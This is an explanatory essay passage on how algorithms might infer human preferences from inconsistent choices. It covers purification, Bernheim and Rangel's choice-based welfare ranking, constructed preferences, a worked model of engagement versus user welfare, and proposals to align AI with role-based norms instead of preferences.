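Purification assumes that a more exact answer exists. Infante and colleagues question this with a thought experiment in which Joe, a cafeteria customer, takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the display. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but perfect attention, knowledge, reasoning and self-control. He knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts don't determine which is better overall, he may still feel drawn to whatever is at the front, and acting on that feeling breaks no rule of reasoning. His choices could therefore depend on the display just as Joe's do.

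If a rational person must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to fill the gaps in his ranking arbitrarily, and there is no reason to think Joe had that ranking all along. Infante and colleagues conclude that purification assumes an "inner rational agent" trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its decisions, and that psychology gives no account of how such an agent would reason.

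Defenders of purification deny that it requires a perfect reasoner inside each person. *The econ within or the econ above* argues that purification can rely on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than procedural rationality, which concerns how she reasons. In their reply to the philosopher Daniel Hausman, Infante and colleagues accept that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise, although he is one of their main targets.

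Structural rationality answers the objection about psychology, but it doesn't fully solve the problem for inference. A person who values the mug at $3.12 in both situations is coherent, and so is one who values it at $7.12 in both. Coherence can show that something has to change, but not what. An algorithm therefore still needs an assumption about which influences are errors, much as in Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result.

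Infante and colleagues suggest using the same methods more modestly, an approach they call regularisation. A doctor may have to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose survey answers contradict each other. She can adjust the answers until they fit a usable model, without claiming that the adjusted preferences were ever in the patient's mind. Similarly, an engineer could use w = 2/3 as a convenient summary for the commuter with the travel app, as long as nobody treats it as her true preference.

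### Keeping only what choices never contradict

In *Beyond revealed preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2009) define welfare by what a person chooses, without searching for hidden preferences. They rank x above y only if, roughly, the person never chooses y when x is available. Bernheim argues that inferring a person's underlying objectives and measuring her well-being directly both face serious conceptual difficulties, which this definition is meant to avoid.

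For the commuter with the travel app, this gives a partial ranking. When she could take either the taxi or the bus, she sometimes takes one and sometimes the other, so neither ranks above the other. If she never walks when she could ride, both rank above walking. A machine can then book either, but it shouldn't tell her to walk. If she has a preference vector, this also narrows it, because the taxi beats walking only when w is above 0.5, so w must be between 0.5 and 1.

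The ranking can't be circular if the person could choose from all the options at once. Suppose x ranked above y, y above z, and z above x. If she were offered all three, any choice would pass over an option ranked above it, which the definition rules out. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any criterion that ranks more pairs must sometimes overrule a choice.

The disadvantage is that the gaps are often where we need an answer. If someone values a mug at $3.12 when choosing and $7.12 when selling, the method can't determine whether she should have the mug or $5. Random errors create more gaps. A commuter with w = 0.7 and β = 1 walks on only 1% of days, but over 300 trips there is a 96% chance that she walks at least once. If she also takes each of the other options at least once, the method can't rank any of them. Without a noise model, it is as fragile as the hard constraints in convex hull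 value iteration.

Bernheim and Rangel propose discarding choices made when something impaired the person's ability to pay attention, process information or carry out her decision. If the app hid the bus at the bottom of a long page on some days, we could ignore her choices on those days. This can restore some rankings, but as with purification, we have to decide which conditions count as impairment. Purification also requires guessing what she would have chosen without the impairment, which Bernheim and Rangel avoid.

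### Preferences that form when someone asks

Some psychologists think that people often have no ready-made preference and construct one when they have to answer. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found a well-known example in 1971. People often chose a bet with a high chance of a small prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, but asked for a higher price to give up the second bet. They seem to focus on the chance of winning when they choose and on the size of the prize when they set a price.

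Random noise doesn't explain such a pattern well, because it would make answers vary without consistently favouring one bet in choices and the other in prices. Noise doesn't explain the mug experiment well either. The researchers randomly assigned students to the two groups, so their tastes should have been about the same on average, yet the median values differed by $4. Someone who believes in a fixed value has to assume a systematic bias to explain these results, and then decide which answer is biased.

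But people don't construct every preference. Almost everyone prefers the cheaper of two identical energy tariffs, however you ask them. Construction seems most likely to matter when options are unfamiliar or hard to compare, as when one saves time and the other saves money. A person may also construct a preference once and then keep to it, so later choices will look consistent even though the first was arbitrary.

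*Constructive Alignment* (2026) applies this view to AI. It describes preferences as layered across time horizons and levels of abstraction. A commuter may want a taxi this morning, want to spend less this year, and want a less hurried life. An algorithm trained on this morning's bookings would learn only the first. If using the taxi app also shapes her preferences, its developers can raise measured preference satisfaction by changing what she wants. *Constructive Alignment* argues that a standard based only on satisfying expressed preferences can't distinguish this from respecting her agency.

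### An impulsive and a reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, models a platform that wants to make its users better off but can observe only their engagement, such as how long they stay. The users have inconsistent preferences, so a user's impulsive self can keep her watching when her reflective self would rather stop.

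A simple example with invented numbers shows why more engagement can mean less welfare. Suppose the first video of the day is worth 4 units to a user's reflective self, after allowing for the time it takes. Every further video is worth −1, because she would rather do something else. Her reflective self decides whether to open the app. After each video, there is a probability p that the next one is so tempting that she watches it on impulse. Otherwise her reflective self regains control and she leaves.

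She watches an average of p ÷ (1 − p) extra videos, so

average number of videos = 1 ÷ (1 − p)

average utility = 4 − p ÷ (1 − p)

| Probability p of continuing on impulse | Average number of videos | Utility to the reflective self |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 6.7 if she opened the app, so she doesn't | −1.7 if she opened it, 0 if she doesn't |

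As the videos become more tempting, her sessions get longer and she gets less from them. Once p passes 0.8, her reflective self expects to lose from opening the app, so she quits. In the full model too, long sessions can give the user very little, and changes can steadily raise engagement until users suddenly go "cold turkey".

More engagement can also be good for her. Suppose the platform leaves p at 0 but improves its content, so that each of the first three videos is worth 4 units. She now watches three videos and gets 12 units. If the platform kept the old content and raised p to 2/3 instead, she would also watch three on average, but she would get only 2 units. We can't tell these cases apart from average session length. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* shows more generally that whether engagement and welfare rise together depends on the direction of the platform's changes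 to its content.

An algorithm that treats every video as the choice of one consistent person will infer from longer sessions that the user likes the videos more. In this model, the decision to open the app is better evidence of her preferences, because the reflective self makes it. Deleting the app or setting a time limit also provides evidence that her viewing history doesn't.

The model assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the ones that count and that they are consistent, an assumption Infante and colleagues reject. They doubt that slow, deliberate thinking reliably produces a complete set of preferences by itself. But they accept that a model with two selves may be reasonable for drug users who repeatedly try to quit and fail. Someone who regrets her evenings on an app and keeps trying to cut down is a similar case. When someone watches for hours and is happy with that,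 we have less reason to put an imagined reflective self's preferences ahead of her own.

### Going beyond preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, questions whether preferences should be the target at all. It sets out four theses that it finds behind much work on alignment:

- Human behaviour is approximately the maximisation of preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
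- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and developers should design AI systems to this standard.
- An AI system that serves one person should act to satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
- An AI system that serves several people should do the same for their combined preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject all four as a foundation. They argue that people form preferences from values and reasons, so preferences are not basic, and that those values may not be comparable on a single scale. A commuter who can't say how many minutes with her children are worth a taxi fare may not have a number at all. This supports Drago and colleagues' decision to let experts call two options incomparable instead of forcing them to choose.

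They propose instead that AI systems follow norms suited to their social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected should agree on those norms. A good human assistant who noticed that her employer always took the first option on a list would probably point this out, or at least vary the order, before drawing conclusions about what he wanted.

One objection is that such norms don't remove the need for inference. Because an assistant's role includes serving the person it works for, it still has to estimate what she would want when it can't ask. A vague norm could also give developers more room to replace her wishes with their own idea of what is good for her. A defender can reply that the norm still changes how the assistant uses its estimate. The assistant can treat an inferred weight as one piece of evidence alongside her stated reasons, and leave a choice to her when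 the evidence doesn't settle it.

### What should an algorithm infer?

The positions call for different kinds of output, even from the same record. For the commuter who takes whichever option the app lists first, they lead to the following:

| Position | Target of inference | Result for this commuter | What a machine can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true preference lies beneath the errors | A preference vector | w between 0.56 and 0.78, if coming first is worth 1 unit | Look for evidence that narrows the range, such as choices with a new option |
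| Only uncontradicted choices count | A partial ranking | Taxi and bus above walking | Book either the taxi or the bus |
| Preferences depend on reasons or on how one asks | Her considered judgement | Not in the record | Show her the times and fares in both orders, and ask her |

Asking for a considered judgement can also provide evidence about which position is right. The statistician Leonard Savage tried this on himself with a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. Imagine a draw from 100 numbered tickets, with these prizes:

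| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Savage at first preferred gamble 1 to gamble 2, but gamble 4 to gamble 3. Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in both gambles, so expected utility theory allows a preference for 1 and 3 or for 2 and 4, but not his combination. When he looked at the problem laid out by ticket, he decided that he preferred gamble 3 to gamble 4, and felt that he had corrected an error.

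Infante and colleagues point out that the answer he reached on reflection wasn't necessarily the only correct one, since he could also have restored consistency by changing his other choice. We could test how much presentation matters by showing many people their own contradictory choices, varying at random how we present them, and asking for a decision. If most people settle on the same answer however we present the choices, that answer is a reasonable target for inference. If their answers depend on the presentation, collecting more data about their past choices won't help us decide which answer to use.
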